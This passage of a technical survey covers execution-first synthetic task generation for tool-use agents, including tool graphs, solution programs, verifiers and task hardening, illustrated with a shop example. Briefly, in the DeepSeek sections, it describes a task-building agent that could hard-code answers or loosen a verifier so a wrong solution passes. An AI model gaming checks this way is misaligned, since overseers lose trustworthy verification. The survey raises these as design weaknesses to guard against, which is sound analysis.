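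*TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method first released in 2025, picks the answer before writing the question. It begins with tasks that need a single tool. In the paper's example, a tool reads the PDF of Apple's 2025 annual report. A language model picks a fact from the text, $383.3 billion, and identifies its relation to the document, which is total revenue. It then writes a question from the document's title and this relation, without mentioning the figure.

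In a test of whether the tool output helps, GPT-4.1 wrote single-tool tasks with and without it. A task passed if an agent with tools could find the answer and a model without tools could not. The pass rate was 43.0% with the tool output and 18.5% without it. This is more direct evidence for running tools first than the comparison with Toucan, because the two conditions differ mainly in whether GPT-4.1 saw the tool output.

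To make a task longer, a search agent looks for something larger that contains the document, and a model replaces the document's title with a description based on it. Shi and colleagues write this as two steps:

(q̂ⁿ⁺¹, iⁿ) = (f_q(iⁿ⁺¹, Rⁿ⁺¹), iⁿ)

(qⁿ⁺¹, a) = (f_m(qⁿ, q̂ⁿ⁺¹, iⁿ), a)

The name of the current document is iⁿ, the name of the larger thing is iⁿ⁺¹, and the relation between them is Rⁿ⁺¹. The function f_q writes an intermediate question, q̂ⁿ⁺¹, whose answer is iⁿ. The function f_m then replaces iⁿ in the old question, qⁿ, with this intermediate question. The final answer, a, does not change.

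In one example, the first question is what percentage of people who are not looking for a job see the value of learning AI skills, according to an article identified by its title. The second version replaces the title with a description of the article, which is on the Coursera Blog and covers content trends in 2024 and growing skills in 2025. The third replaces the blog's name with a description of the blog, and the fourth replaces Coursera's name with "global online learning platform" and a few details. The answer to all four versions is 49%.

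The task is now supposed to take four steps, but every version includes the phrase about people who are not looking for a job, so an agent might find the article by searching for that phrase and skip the other steps. *TaskCraft* does not test for this, because no agent attempts the extended question. Language models only check the wording and whether the answer is easy to guess. The method can therefore produce tasks that its own agents cannot solve, but nobody has confirmed how many steps the finished task takes.

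The method can also join two questions side by side, for example by asking for both Apple's earnings per share and its price-to-earnings ratio. It produced about 41,000 tasks in total. Most of those based on web pages had one step, and about 6% had five or more.

Some extensions are clearly flawed. One replaced the title "Travel Trends 2025 — Our Annual Report" with "2025 Annual Travel Trends Report", which names the same document and so adds no step. Another included the approximate value of a proposed merger, $34.5 billion, in a question whose answer was the exact value, also $34.5 billion. People who reviewed 48 extended tasks judged 82.3% of the extensions valid.

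### Where a language model writes the answer

All three systems run tools before writing a question, but in each, a language model still produces the reference answer. The model's task at that point differs between systems, and so do its likely mistakes.

DIVE's generator writes the question and answer together and may have to do calculations. In a medical sample, the answer includes the difference between two tablet strengths of the drug ertugliflozin (15 − 5 = 10 mg) and the number of brand names for another drug (four). If the collector used a code tool, the calculation may already be in the evidence, but the loop doesn't require this. For Ruiz, the generator has to work out 143.00 in its own text. A current model will rarely get this sum wrong, but choosing which orders to exclude from a list of 80 is harder.

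SyntheticAgentTraceQA writes its answers last, after accepting the trace. The model that wrote the workflow also checks the trace and writes the questions and answers. If it misunderstands what "returned" means in the shop's data, it will probably repeat the mistake at every stage, and its own check will not catch it.

*TaskCraft* avoids most calculation by using a fact from the tool output as the answer. This makes the answer less likely to be wrong, but the question can still be ambiguous. In a human review of 60 single-tool tasks, Shi and colleagues found that 95.0% were accurate but only 83.3% had a single correct answer. On the rest, an agent can give a correct answer that differs from the reference.

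A newer system checks the wording by carrying out the request. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, published in October, let an agent explore software that they can reset, such as a workspace or a simulated service, and record what it achieves. Suppose it cancels Ruiz's 90-euro order. A language model then writes a request, such as "Cancel Ana Ruiz's latest order", without listing the steps. The system restores the initial data, and an agent carries out the request. Yuan and colleagues accept the result only if

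φ(s′) = φ(s)

where s is the final state of the data after the exploration, s′ is the final state after the second run, and φ removes details that do not matter, which could include the time of the cancellation. If the request said "first order" by mistake, an agent that followed it would cancel the wrong one, and the states would differ. For a task of this kind no model has to write a reference answer, because the recorded state takes its place. When a task only asks for information, the system instead checks that the agent's answer rests on the recorded evidence.

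The method produced 13,824 demonstrations, with about six tool calls each. It has a weakness as a test of the request, because the agent in the second run also receives a guide drawn from the exploration. If the request said only "Cancel Ana Ruiz's order", the guide could still lead the agent to her 90-euro order, and the states would match. Yuan and colleagues remove the guide from the training examples, so the model would be trained on an example in which the agent picks the right order for no visible reason.

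## Sampling chains of tool calls from a dependency graph

DIVE and SyntheticAgentTraceQA both rely on a language model to decide what sort of calls to make. Another way to choose calls is to use a tool graph, which records which calls can follow which others. A program picks a random path through the graph, and the generator runs the calls along it.

### The shop as a graph

Each node in a tool graph is a tool. An edge from one tool to another means that the first tool's output can supply an input to the second, or that the first tool changes data that the second reads.

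Suppose the shop adds a tool called cancel_order, which takes an order number. One edge runs from find_customer to list_orders, because list_orders needs the customer number C17. Another runs from list_orders to cancel_order, because the list contains the order numbers. A third runs back from cancel_order to list_orders. It passes no value, but the same list_orders call returns a different list after a cancellation.

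The tool get_rate needs only two currency codes, which a user can supply, so no other tool has to come before it. This is a problem for the Ruiz question, because a walk that starts at find_customer and follows only these three edges cannot reach get_rate. The designer of a tool graph therefore has to decide how strong a connection must be to count as an edge.

### Edges that a language model judges

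Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe an early system of this kind, AgentScaler, in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*. They collected more than 30,000 APIs and linked tools with similar parameters:

E = {(i, j) | sim(φ(Pᵢ), φ(Pⱼ)) > τ, i ≠ j}

Here Pᵢ is the parameter list of tool i, and φ turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The function sim measures how close two vectors are, and τ is a threshold. A clustering algorithm then sorts the linked tools into more than 1,000 domains, each with its own database.

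Similarity is a rough guide to dependency. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that find_customer comes before list_orders. Two tools that take a customer number will also look similar, even if neither supplies it. Fang and colleagues therefore have a language model examine every pair of tools within a domain. Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) note in *ToolWeave* that a system that matches parameter names may wrongly connect create_support_ticket to cancel_movie_ticket because both use a field called ticket_id.

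To make a task, AgentScaler starts at a random tool and follows edges until it reaches a maximum number of steps or a tool with no outgoing edge. At each step it generates arguments, runs the call on the database and tracks how the data change. Running the calls exposes some false edges. For example, a call to cancel a cinema ticket will usually fail if it is given a support ticket's number. But if a cinema ticket happens to have the same number, the call will succeed and cancel that ticket.

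*Agent-World* avoids dead ends by linking every tool to every other. A language model sorts the links into three kinds:

| Link | Weight | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | The second tool's input has to come from the first tool | find_customer to list_orders |
| Weak | 2 | The input can come from the first tool or from elsewhere | list_orders and get_rate, since the list shows that the prices are in euros |
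| Independent | 1 | No inputs connect the tools | find_customer and get_rate |

The walk is more likely to follow links with higher weights. If the probabilities are proportional to the weights, a walk at find_customer goes next to list_orders with probability 3/5, to get_rate with probability 1/5, and to cancel_order with probability 1/5.

After a strong or weak link, the generator passes the previous tool's output to the next tool. After an independent link, it picks a valid value at random from the database. A chain that goes directly from find_customer to cancel_order could therefore look up Ana Ruiz and cancel another customer's order. A language model reviews each chain to remove redundant steps and check its logic, which should catch some of these mismatches.

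The model also drafts a question before the calls run. Afterward, it revises the question to fit the results and writes the reference answer and a list of grading criteria. As in DIVE, the model may have to do the arithmetic itself. For tasks that involve loops or totals, *Agent-World* has a separate method in which a program computes the answer.

### Tools that need more than one earlier output

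A plain random walk may reach a tool that needs several inputs before it has collected them all. Suppose refund_order takes an order number from list_orders and a payment number from find_payment. A walk that goes from list_orders to refund_order has the order number but may not have the payment number.

*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by working backwards. A language model first sorts inputs into external ones, which a user could reasonably supply, such as a city, and internal ones, such as a hotel's number in a booking system. Before the sampler adds a tool to the chain, it checks that each required internal input is available. If one is missing, the sampler picks an earlier tool that produces it, then checks that tool's inputs in the same way. It goes back at most three levels, so a tool whose requirements go back further could still lack an input.

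*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) builds chains forwards, adding a tool only when every tool with an edge to it is already in the chain. In the shop, find_customer and get_rate are available from the start, list_orders becomes available after find_customer, and refund_order becomes available after both list_orders and find_payment.

This puts the calls in the right order, but it is too strict when two tools can supply the same input. If the shop could also find customers by email address, list_orders could run only after both searches. The method also needs a graph without cycles, and Zhou and colleagues remove any they find. The shop's graph has a cycle because list_orders leads to cancel_order and back. Breaking it could rule out a sensible task in which the agent cancels an order and then checks that it was cancelled.

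### Edges taken from recorded calls

ToolSpace, published in November 2026, does not ask a model which tools belong together. Dong and colleagues argue that real services are too noisy for anyone to judge this reliably from descriptions. They collected over 200,000 records of agents using tools, many of them on real MCP servers, and built the graph from pairs of adjacent calls. Fixed rules identify three kinds of edge:

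- **Data:** the second call uses a value from the first call's output, and the field types match.
- **State:** the first call changes an object, and the second reads or changes the same object.
- **Retry:** the first call returns an error, the agent switches to another tool, and that call succeeds.

In the finished graph, 69% of edges are data edges, 25% are state edges and 6% are retry edges. The nodes are finer than in the earlier graphs because each arrangement of a tool's arguments counts as a separate node. For example, listing all of a customer's orders and listing only the returned ones would be two nodes. The 2,042 tools yield 77,760 nodes, averaging 2.3 outgoing edges each.

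Each edge has a weight:

w(vᵢ, vⱼ) = Nᵢⱼ / Nᵢ

Nᵢ is the number of times node vᵢ occurs in the records, and Nᵢⱼ is the number of times vⱼ comes immediately after it. If list_orders occurs 1,000 times and cancel_order comes next in 300 of them, the weight is 0.3. Dong and colleagues remove rare edges, as well as data edges based on a coincidental match, such as when two calls both contain the common setting limit=10.

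Frequency alone would not be enough to establish a dependency. *SkillGraph* (2026) builds a similar graph from 49,831 successful ToolLLM traces, with weights based on how often one tool follows another, and cautions that an edge does not prove that data passed between the two. ToolSpace's rules require a data, state or retry relation as well as a frequent sequence. They check only adjacent calls, so they miss a dependency whenever the agent makes another call in between. With this many records, a common pair will probably appear side by side somewhere, but a rare one may not.

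ToolSpace then makes a chain as follows:

1. Start at a node, with a database and its initial snapshot s₀.
2. Look at the current node's neighbors and keep the admissible ones, meaning those whose inputs can come from earlier outputs or the current data, and whose conditions the data meet.
3. Choose one of these at random, with probability P(v′ | v) = w(v, v′) / Σᵤ w(v, u), where the sum covers only admissible neighbors.
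4. Run the call and save a new snapshot.
5. If the call fails, or the data do not change as the edge implies, roll back to the previous snapshot and choose another neighbor. Discard the chain if it stays stuck after repeated rollbacks.
6. Stop when the chain has the required number of calls and covers the required number of environments.

Suppose a walk has just listed Ruiz's orders. The neighbors are cancel_order (weight 0.3), get_rate (0.2), and track_parcel (0.1). None of her orders has a parcel number, so track_parcel is not admissible. The walk goes to cancel_order with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% and to get_rate with probability 40%. If it goes to get_rate, it has made the calls for the Ruiz question. Real chains can be much longer, such as one walk on the project's website that made 28 calls across six environments and needed two rollbacks. A language model turns each finished chain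 into a task and a set of automatic checks, and ToolSpace keeps the task if a replay passes every check.

Retry edges partly address Zeng and colleagues' objection about missing refusals. But they conflict with rollback, which discards the failed calls that retry edges start from.

### Where each argument comes from

Dong and colleagues require every argument in a chain to be traceable to the question, the initial state or an earlier output. In the Ruiz chain, the customer's name comes from the question, C17 from find_customer and "EUR" from list_orders. "USD" also has to come from the question, which a model writes after the walk, so the model must mention dollars in it.

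Without such a rule, invented arguments are common. Khandelwal and colleagues found them in more than half of the dialogues from earlier generators. Their system, which plans the source of each argument in advance, reduced the share to about 20%. The comparison covers systems that make up both tool calls and their outputs, so the rate would probably be lower where real tools reject invented values.

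The rule has a gap because a value can be in the initial state without being visible to the agent. Suppose the shop's database contains the discount code SPRING10, and the walk uses it in a call. If neither the question nor any tool output reveals the code, the agent cannot know it. Replaying the calls will not expose the problem because the replay reuses the stored arguments, but having an agent attempt the task might.

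### What ToolSpace's ablation isolates

To see which parts of the method matter, Dong and colleagues changed one part at a time, made new training data and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. They tested each version on five benchmarks, including AutomationBench, which covers office workflows, and τ³-Bench Banking, which covers customer service at a bank:

| Version | AutomationBench | τ³-Bench Banking | Average of five |
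|---|---|---|---|
| Full ToolSpace | 45.8 | 34.0 | 49.1 |
| No retry edges | 43.9 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| No rollback | 41.0 | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| All edges equally likely | 39.6 | 28.4 | 44.4 |
| Edges judged by a model | 37.8 | 26.7 | 42.3 |
| No state edges | 36.5 | 21.5 | 42.0 |
| No data edges | 38.2 | 29.8 | 41.7 |

They conclude that edges should come from actual calls instead of a model's judgment. The 8.0-point drop on AutomationBench supports this, but it may have two causes. A model can propose an edge that never occurs in the records, and such an edge has no observed frequency to use as a weight. If the model-judged version therefore lost its weights too, it is fairer to compare it with the version in which all edges are equally likely. That version scores 39.6 and 28.4, only 1.8 and 1.7 points higher than the model-judged one. Most of the benefit might then come from knowing which combinations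 are common rather than which are possible.

Removing rollback may also lower scores by reducing the amount of training data. Rollback lets chains continue when they would otherwise fail, so removing it could leave fewer or shorter ones. In a separate experiment, training on half of the data lowered the AutomationBench score by 4.6 points, about the same as the 4.8 points lost without rollback. The published comparison gives only final scores, so it cannot show whether rollback improves the chains or just produces more of them.

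The ablation also does not test execution-first generation itself, because every version in the comparison includes execution. It does not test *Agent-World* either, because the model-judged version keeps the rest of ToolSpace. Even that version scored far above the untrained model's 8.2 on AutomationBench.

### Composing tools by type

A graph needs a model or a set of records to supply its edges. RandomWorld, which Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) present in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, uses types instead. A type says what kind of value something is, and RandomWorld's 73 basic types are much finer than "text" or "number". They include movie titles, hotel ratings and prices. A tool can follow if some available value has type Y, the tool requires type X, and

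Y ≤ X

which means that Y is the same as X or a special case of it. An actor's name is a special case of a person's name, so a tool that takes any person's name will accept it. With separate types for support tickets and cinema tickets, the false link in Khandelwal and colleagues' example could not arise.

RandomWorld first picks the types of value that the user will supply, then adds compatible tools until the chain has between two and eight calls. The last tool's output is the answer. RandomWorld then removes every call that does not contribute to this answer, directly or through other calls, and adds new ones until every call contributes. This step, which random walks lack on their own, would remove an exchange-rate lookup from a chain about Ruiz's orders if nothing used the rate.

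The weakness is in the tools, because the types ensure that values fit together but not that they are true. GPT-4o invented names and descriptions for 550 of the tools, and each returns a random value of the right type. RandomWorld stores the value so that repeating a call gives the same result. In one published task, a tool that is supposed to extract the year from a date receives a date in 2041 and returns 2011. An agent that read the year from the date itself would use 2041 in the rest of the task and fail.

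### Chains that run but serve no purpose

That task is also absurd. It asks the agent to take the year of a recent tweet from a city known for Afghan food, find a recipe for the weekday corresponding to that year, and subtract the year from the recipe's rating. The reference answer is −2008.6. Another task asks for a Starbucks item whose calories match an Uber driver's rating. Both tasks passed RandomWorld's filters. One of these filters tests whether a language model can reach the answer, but it doesn't check whether anyone would want the task done.

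Graph walks have the same problem. Khandelwal and colleagues report that these walks often produce sequences that match no meaningful task. Each step depends on the tool used just before it, so every consecutive pair of calls can make sense even when the whole sequence does not. A walk might look up Ruiz, list her orders, get the euro-to-dollar exchange rate, and use it to convert the price of a hotel room. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) adds that walks drift toward a few simple, well-connected tools, which leads to shallow tasks.

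Several systems filter or steer the chains:

- Khandelwal and colleagues restrict them to common shapes, such as gathering two pieces of information before acting. A language model then writes a goal for each chain and scores how well they match.
- *ASTRA* (2026) has a language model propose tasks together with the calls that would solve them, and walks only along transitions found in these proposals. It then discards chains whose tasks make no sense.
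- *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) keeps separate counts of short runs of tools from sequences that a language model judged plausible and implausible. It favors the next tool if the run it completes is common in the first group and rare in the second.

All three depend on a language model's estimate of what people want. ToolSpace's weights should be better evidence because they are based on what agents actually did. But a large part of its records comes from Toucan, where real tools carried out requests written by a language model, so a common sequence there may reflect the requests that models tend to write. The walk also still chooses each tool based only on the one before it.

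It is unclear how much this harms training. Sullivan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on RandomWorld's tasks and tested them on NESTFUL, a benchmark of chained calls. The Qwen-based model went from solving 28% of tasks to 32%, so practice on pointless chains can teach something useful. However, the Llama-based model fell from 16% to 4%.

A chain without a purpose also makes it harder to write a natural question, because no single goal implies all the steps, so the writer has to list them. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite such lists as ordinary requests, leaving out steps that an agent could infer. In a test with 250 training conversations of each kind, the rewritten ones raised scores on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

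## Writing a solution program whose run gives the answer

Many ordinary requests do not fit a chain of tool calls, which has a fixed number of steps in a fixed order. To find out what each customer in Madrid spent last year, an agent has to call list_orders once per customer, and it needs an earlier call to learn how many customers there are. "Refund the order if it cost less than 50 euros, otherwise offer a discount" leads to different calls depending on the price. Computing a total is usually not a tool call, so a generator that stores only the calls needs a language model to do the sum.

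A trace can record the calls made in one such case, but not the rule behind them, such as one call per customer. A solution program contains the rule. For the question about Ana Ruiz, it could look like this:

```python
customer = find_customer("Ana Ruiz")
total = 0
for order in list_orders(customer):
    if not order["returned"]:
        total += order["euros"]
print(f"{total * get_rate('EUR', 'USD'):.2f}")
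```

The loop goes through the three orders, the condition skips the one she returned, and the last line converts 130 euros and prints 143.00.

The program calls only tools that the agent has, so a successful run shows that those tools are enough to produce the answer. Running the program also computes the answer, so a model doesn't have to write it directly. A model still writes the program, but the same lines work for three orders or 300. A program can run successfully without doing what the question asks.

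The program also gives the right answer when the data changes. If Ruiz sends back the 90-euro order, a new run prints 44.00. SynthAPI, the generator in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, uses this to create more tasks by keeping the instruction, verifier and solution program and swapping in a new starting database. For the Ruiz question, this only works if the program looks up the customer number on each run. A program that contains "C17" would fetch someone else's orders, or none, from a database where Ruiz has a different number.

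### DeepSeek's workflow

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a model released that December, DeepSeek describes an agent that builds the data, the tools and the task, along with code to solve and check it:

1. The agent receives a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox (an isolated computer) with a command line and a search tool. It finds or generates suitable data and stores them in a database.
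2. It writes a set of tools for this data, each as a function.
3. It proposes a simple task, together with two Python functions. The solution function solves the task, and the verification function checks the result.
4. It runs the solution and passes the result to the verification function. If the check fails, the agent changes one function or the other until the result passes.
5. It makes the task harder and updates both functions. If the tools no longer suffice, it adds new ones.

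DeepSeek dropped the tasks that its model failed in all 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These made up about 5% of its agent tasks. The rest, for coding, web search and data analysis, used real tools.

DeepSeek allows the solution function only to call the tools and do calculations. It may not call other functions or read the database directly, because it could then use data that the agent solving the task cannot reach. Suppose the shop's database has a column for returns, but list_orders outputs only the prices. A program that reads the database directly gets 143.00, and the verification function accepts it, but an agent that sees only three prices cannot tell which order Ruiz sent back. Because DeepSeek's rule limits the solution function to the same three prices, the agent building the task may notice the problem in time to add a tool that lists returns.

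The rule leaves a gap, because the agent that writes the solution also built the database. It could hard-code C17 instead of looking it up, or even hard-code the final answer. A function whose only line is "return 143.00" calls nothing forbidden and never reads the database.

SynthAPI's rule is looser. Its solution program may change data only through the agent's tools, but the model that writes the program has access to the whole database. The program can therefore contain a value that an agent has no way to find, like the discount code SPRING10 in the ToolSpace example.

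### A task with many valid answers

DeepSeek's published example is a request for a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, from October 1 to 3, 2025. The traveler wants no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant twice, and everything on a given day has to be in that day's city. The second day has extra conditions that depend on the price of the hotel:

| Hotel, yuan per night | Restaurants | Attraction ticket |
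|---|---|---|
| 800 or more | Both rated at least 4.0, and under 350 yuan together | Under 120 yuan |
| 500–800 | At least one rated 4.0 or higher | Under 180 yuan |
| 200–500 | At least one rated 3.2 or higher | No limit |

The agent has one tool for submitting the itinerary and 14 for looking things up, such as one that lists all hotels in a city. For each day it has to submit a city, a hotel, an attraction and two restaurants.

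If ten cities each had ten hotels, ten attractions and ten restaurants, there would be about 500 trillion itineraries without repeats. A program can check one of them in a moment by looking up the 15 names, confirming that none occurs twice and that each place is in the right city, and applying the table row that matches the hotel. DeepSeek chose tasks of this kind because they are hard to solve but easy to check.

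The number of itineraries exaggerates the difficulty, since an agent that books a 300-yuan hotel for the second night has only one easy condition left to meet. Still, the tasks seem hard on the whole. On a random sample of 50, DeepSeek's experimental model solved 12%, and the best proprietary model it tested solved 62%. Faulty verification functions may have caused some of the failures.

The solution program has a different role here than in the Ruiz question, where only one number is right and the program's output can serve as the reference answer. Many itineraries can be right for the traveler, so the one that the solution function finds only proves that the request can be met. The verification function has to judge the agent's itinerary without comparing it to that one, and it must accept correct itineraries that nobody has thought of.

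### Other ways to arrange the work

Several later systems use the same parts in a different order. *Agent-World* uses a program-based method as well as graph walks. *AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, uses ordinary programs for some tasks and optimization software for others. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from coding problems that already have solutions.

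| System | Order of work |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Data, tools, then a task with its solution and verifier |
| Agent-World | Data, tools, question, solution, verifier |
| SynthAPI | Tools, instruction, verifier, data, solution |
| AgentOmnia, ordinary programs | Tools, data, program and draft task, final wording and verifier |
| AgentOmnia, optimization software | Optimal result, then question, data, tools and grading criteria |
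| CodeGym | Coding problem with solution, tools, expected answers, program that calls the tools |

Agent-World and SynthAPI write the question before any solution runs, so they are not strictly execution-first. Like DIVE, though, they add a task to the collection only after a program has solved it with real tool calls. If a model writes a question about a customer who does not exist, the program cannot find the data it needs, and the task is left out.

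In *Agent-World*, a language model reads the descriptions of the tools and the database and writes a complex question. It then writes a script that uses loops, conditions and statistics to solve the question. If the script crashes, the model receives the error and repairs the script. The output of the first successful run becomes the reference answer. The model then writes a verification script, which can check both the agent's answer and the final state of the database.

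SynthAPI mostly produces tasks that change the database, such as placing an order. Its prompt excludes questions, such as what a product costs. The verifier therefore mainly checks the database. Every tool must use four basic functions that create, read, update or delete a record. The database logs each use of these functions, so the verifier can also check the steps an agent took. SynthAPI accepts a task only if the verifier fails the untouched database and passes the one that the solution leaves behind.

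AgentOmnia drafts each of its 2,204 program-based tasks from the program's logic and adjusts the wording once the program has run without errors. The program puts its results into named fields, such as the chosen order and the total, and a verifier can compare these fields one by one.

### Finding the best answer

Some tasks require the best option, not just a valid one. Suppose Ruiz has a 100-euro voucher and wants to use as much of it as possible on items that cost 70, 55, 45 and 20 euros. Starting with the most expensive item gives 70 + 20 = 90 euros, but 55 + 45 uses the whole voucher. The 90-euro answer is wrong but breaks no rule, so a verifier that checks only the rules will accept it. A short program can try every combination of four items, but scheduling a hospital's staff requires a solver, which is software designed to find the best solution to such problems.

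AgentOmnia makes such tasks in two modes. In one, which produced 1,848 tasks, a language model receives a schema that lists the decisions, the constraints and the goal, and works out the answer itself without running a solver. The Huawei team concedes that this answer may not be the best one, so an agent also passes if it finds something better. In the voucher example, if the model settles on 90 euros, an agent passes whether it finds the 100-euro combination or also stops at 90. The model's mistake therefore leads to false acceptances instead of false rejections.

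The other mode, which produced 2,454 tasks, runs a real solver first and then builds the question, data and tools around its result. The answer is as reliable as the solver, and running the solver again reproduces it. However, someone has to prepare a solver for each type of problem, and the schema is easier to extend to new subjects. Because the solver works on its input data without the agent's tools, its result can't show that the tools supply everything the agent needs. AgentOmnia therefore also runs a separate sequence of tool calls for each task, with repairs where necessary.

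### Starting from a problem that already has an answer

CodeGym takes coding problems from an existing collection, each with code that solves it. A language model turns pieces of that code into tools. In the paper's example, the agent must find the number closest to K in a sorted list it cannot see. One tool returns the list's length and K, another returns the number at a given position, and a third submits the answer. If K is 8 and the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, the agent looks up the third, first and second numbers (9, 2 and 5) and submits 9.

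Du and colleagues run the original code on a set of test inputs to get the reference answers. They then have a model write ten candidate programs that try to solve the problem using only the tools. They keep the environment if at least one program gives the reference answer for every input. If none does, the tools may be insufficient, or the model may have failed ten times on a solvable problem.

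Because of this design, a program that calls the tools must give the same answer as code that existed before the tools. Among the other systems, only AgentOmnia has such an independent answer, and only when it uses a real solver. The wording of the task can still cause trouble. If K were 7, the numbers 5 and 9 would be equally close. The original code returns one of them, and an agent that submits the other gets no reward, even if the task description never mentions ties.

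After filtering, CodeGym has more than 80,000 tasks in 13,000 environments. The average solution takes about 44 steps and uses six or seven tools, which makes it far longer than most chains that graph walks produce. But the tasks are less realistic, because few people would ask an assistant to search a hidden list one number at a time.

### One model may write every part

In Agent-World, GPT-OSS-120B writes the questions, solutions and verifiers. In SynthAPI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes these and also the tools and data. As in SyntheticAgentTraceQA, the model can then repeat one misunderstanding in every part, so the parts can agree with one another and still be wrong.

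Running the code does not help catch a misunderstanding of the instruction, because such a mistake seldom causes a crash. Without the line that skips returned orders, the program for Ruiz would still run and print the wrong answer, 209.00. Agent-World is especially exposed to this problem because its model is given the solution and its answer when it writes the verifier, so it may build 209.00 into the check. SynthAPI's order is safer because its model writes the verifier from the instruction and the tools before any solution exists. A careless error in one won't necessarily recur in the other, though a misreading of the instruction probably will.

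DeepSeek's trip request can be misread in several ways. "Starting from Hangzhou" could mean that the traveler spends the first day there or leaves for another city that morning. A hotel that costs exactly 500 yuan falls into two price ranges with different conditions. If the agent assumes that the first day must be in Hangzhou, its solution will put the traveler there and its verification function will require it. The solution then passes, and the verification function rejects every itinerary that begins somewhere else. The repair step does not guard against such errors, because the agent may change either function. When a correct verification function rejects a wrong solution, the agent can loosen the verification function instead of fixing the solution.

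### How often the checks are wrong

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models write verifiers in *VerifierBench*. They gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 tasks and asked for a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects the others. They ran each verifier on hidden test solutions. Depending on the model that wrote them, the verifiers accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra did best overall, with verifiers that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. On tasks that involve a changing environment state, which are the closest to the shop, the average model's verifiers accepted 27.7% of valid solutions.

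These rates do not directly apply to the generators above, because the models in VerifierBench had no working solution to run. In the records Yin and colleagues analyzed, 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything. A generator that runs its own solution would detect such a verifier immediately.

Even after a model repairs a verifier to accept its own test solution, the verifier may still reject other valid solutions. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless one for looking up a customer's past disputes. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that tool. The model's test solution didn't use it, so a verifier repaired until that solution passed might still have rejected the other nine.

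Running the solution does even less to prevent false acceptances, because a verifier that is too lenient will accept the solution too. Verifiers in VerifierBench accepted 4% to 21% of invalid solutions, and this range may understate the risk. A verifier that rejects everything never accepts an invalid solution, so once a generator has removed such verifiers, the rest will accept a larger share of invalid solutions on average.

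Agents that check their own work show a similar pattern. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten command-line agents. When an agent's check reported an error, the error was real 92.65% of the time on average, but many wrong results also passed the check. By analogy, when a solution and a verifier written by the same model disagree, something is probably wrong, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

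Whether a second model would help seems to depend on which model it is. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compares two related OpenAI models that judge finished work. The stronger one was better at finding the relevant evidence, but both misread some tasks in the same way. For example, both rejected a correct video-processing program because it imported a standard library that the task had not listed. These are selected cases, so they do not show how often the models share mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as graders, and finds that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Those models were judging work against written criteria, not writing programs, but the result suggests that a verifier from another developer's model would expose many mistakes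 that a single model would repeat.

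## Making a task harder while keeping its answer

A question written straight from an execution trace often reveals the steps in the trace. For Ana Ruiz, a first draft might read: "Find Ana Ruiz with find_customer, list her orders, leave out the returned one, and convert the rest with get_rate." An agent only has to follow the instructions. If it succeeds on every attempt, the task provides no signal for reinforcement learning, so many generators make their questions harder before using them.

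TASTE, the generator in *A Matter of TASTE*, writes tests for customer-service agents. It deliberately starts with wordy, step-by-step requests and makes them harder only after checking that the plain versions work. A failure on a plain version suggests a fault in the task, which is harder to conclude once the request is confusing and a failure could have many causes.

A generator can change the wording, the toolset, the tool outputs or the solution itself. Whether the stored answer survives depends mostly on which of these it changes:

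| What changes | In the shop | Is 143.00 still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Remove the tool names and the order of the steps | Yes, if the request still means the same |
| Toolset | Add a weather tool | Yes |
| Toolset | Add a second source of exchange rates | Only if both give 1.10 |
| Tool outputs | Bury the rate in a long system log | Yes |
| Tool outputs | Replace the rate with an error message | No, the agent should report the failure |
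| Solution | Ask for the total in British pounds | No, the generator has to fetch another rate |

### Taking the steps out of the question

Removing tool names from the request is the safest change. *C-World* (2026) replaces "use slack_post_message" with "send the summary to the team". Its agents have to search an index of 5,571 tools for the ones they need, which would be much easier if the request named them. *Agent-World* bans tool names and database details from the first draft, and a later rewrite also hides the order of the steps. These changes don't affect the calls or their outputs, so the tools don't have to be run again.

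A generator can also leave whole steps out of the request. The system in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling* (2026) generates the tool calls first and then chooses which of them the request will mention. The request "How much did Ana Ruiz spend, in dollars, on the orders she kept?" doesn't mention an exchange rate, but the agent needs one to answer. Leaving out a step is safe as long as the goal still requires it.

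Replacing a precise phrase with a vaguer one is riskier. Suppose "the orders she kept" becomes "what she ended up paying for", and list_orders also shows a 5-euro delivery fee for each order. An agent that counts only the goods gets 143.00. One that adds the fees for the two orders she kept gets (130 + 10) × 1.10 = 154.00. If the shop doesn't refund delivery on returned goods, Ruiz paid three fees, and the total is 159.50. All three answers are reasonable, but the verifier accepts only 143.00. If no tool showed the fees, the agent could compute only 143.00, so how vague a question can safely be depends partly on what the tools return.

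Replaying the stored calls will not reveal this problem, because they return 143.00 whatever the question says. The generator has to look for other answers. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes how to do this for search questions. One agent proposes answers using search tools, and another compares them with the reference answer. If a different answer also fits the question, the system adds another fact about the intended answer and rewrites the question. In the shop example, adding "not counting delivery" would be enough. The extra fact makes the question clearer but may also make it easier.

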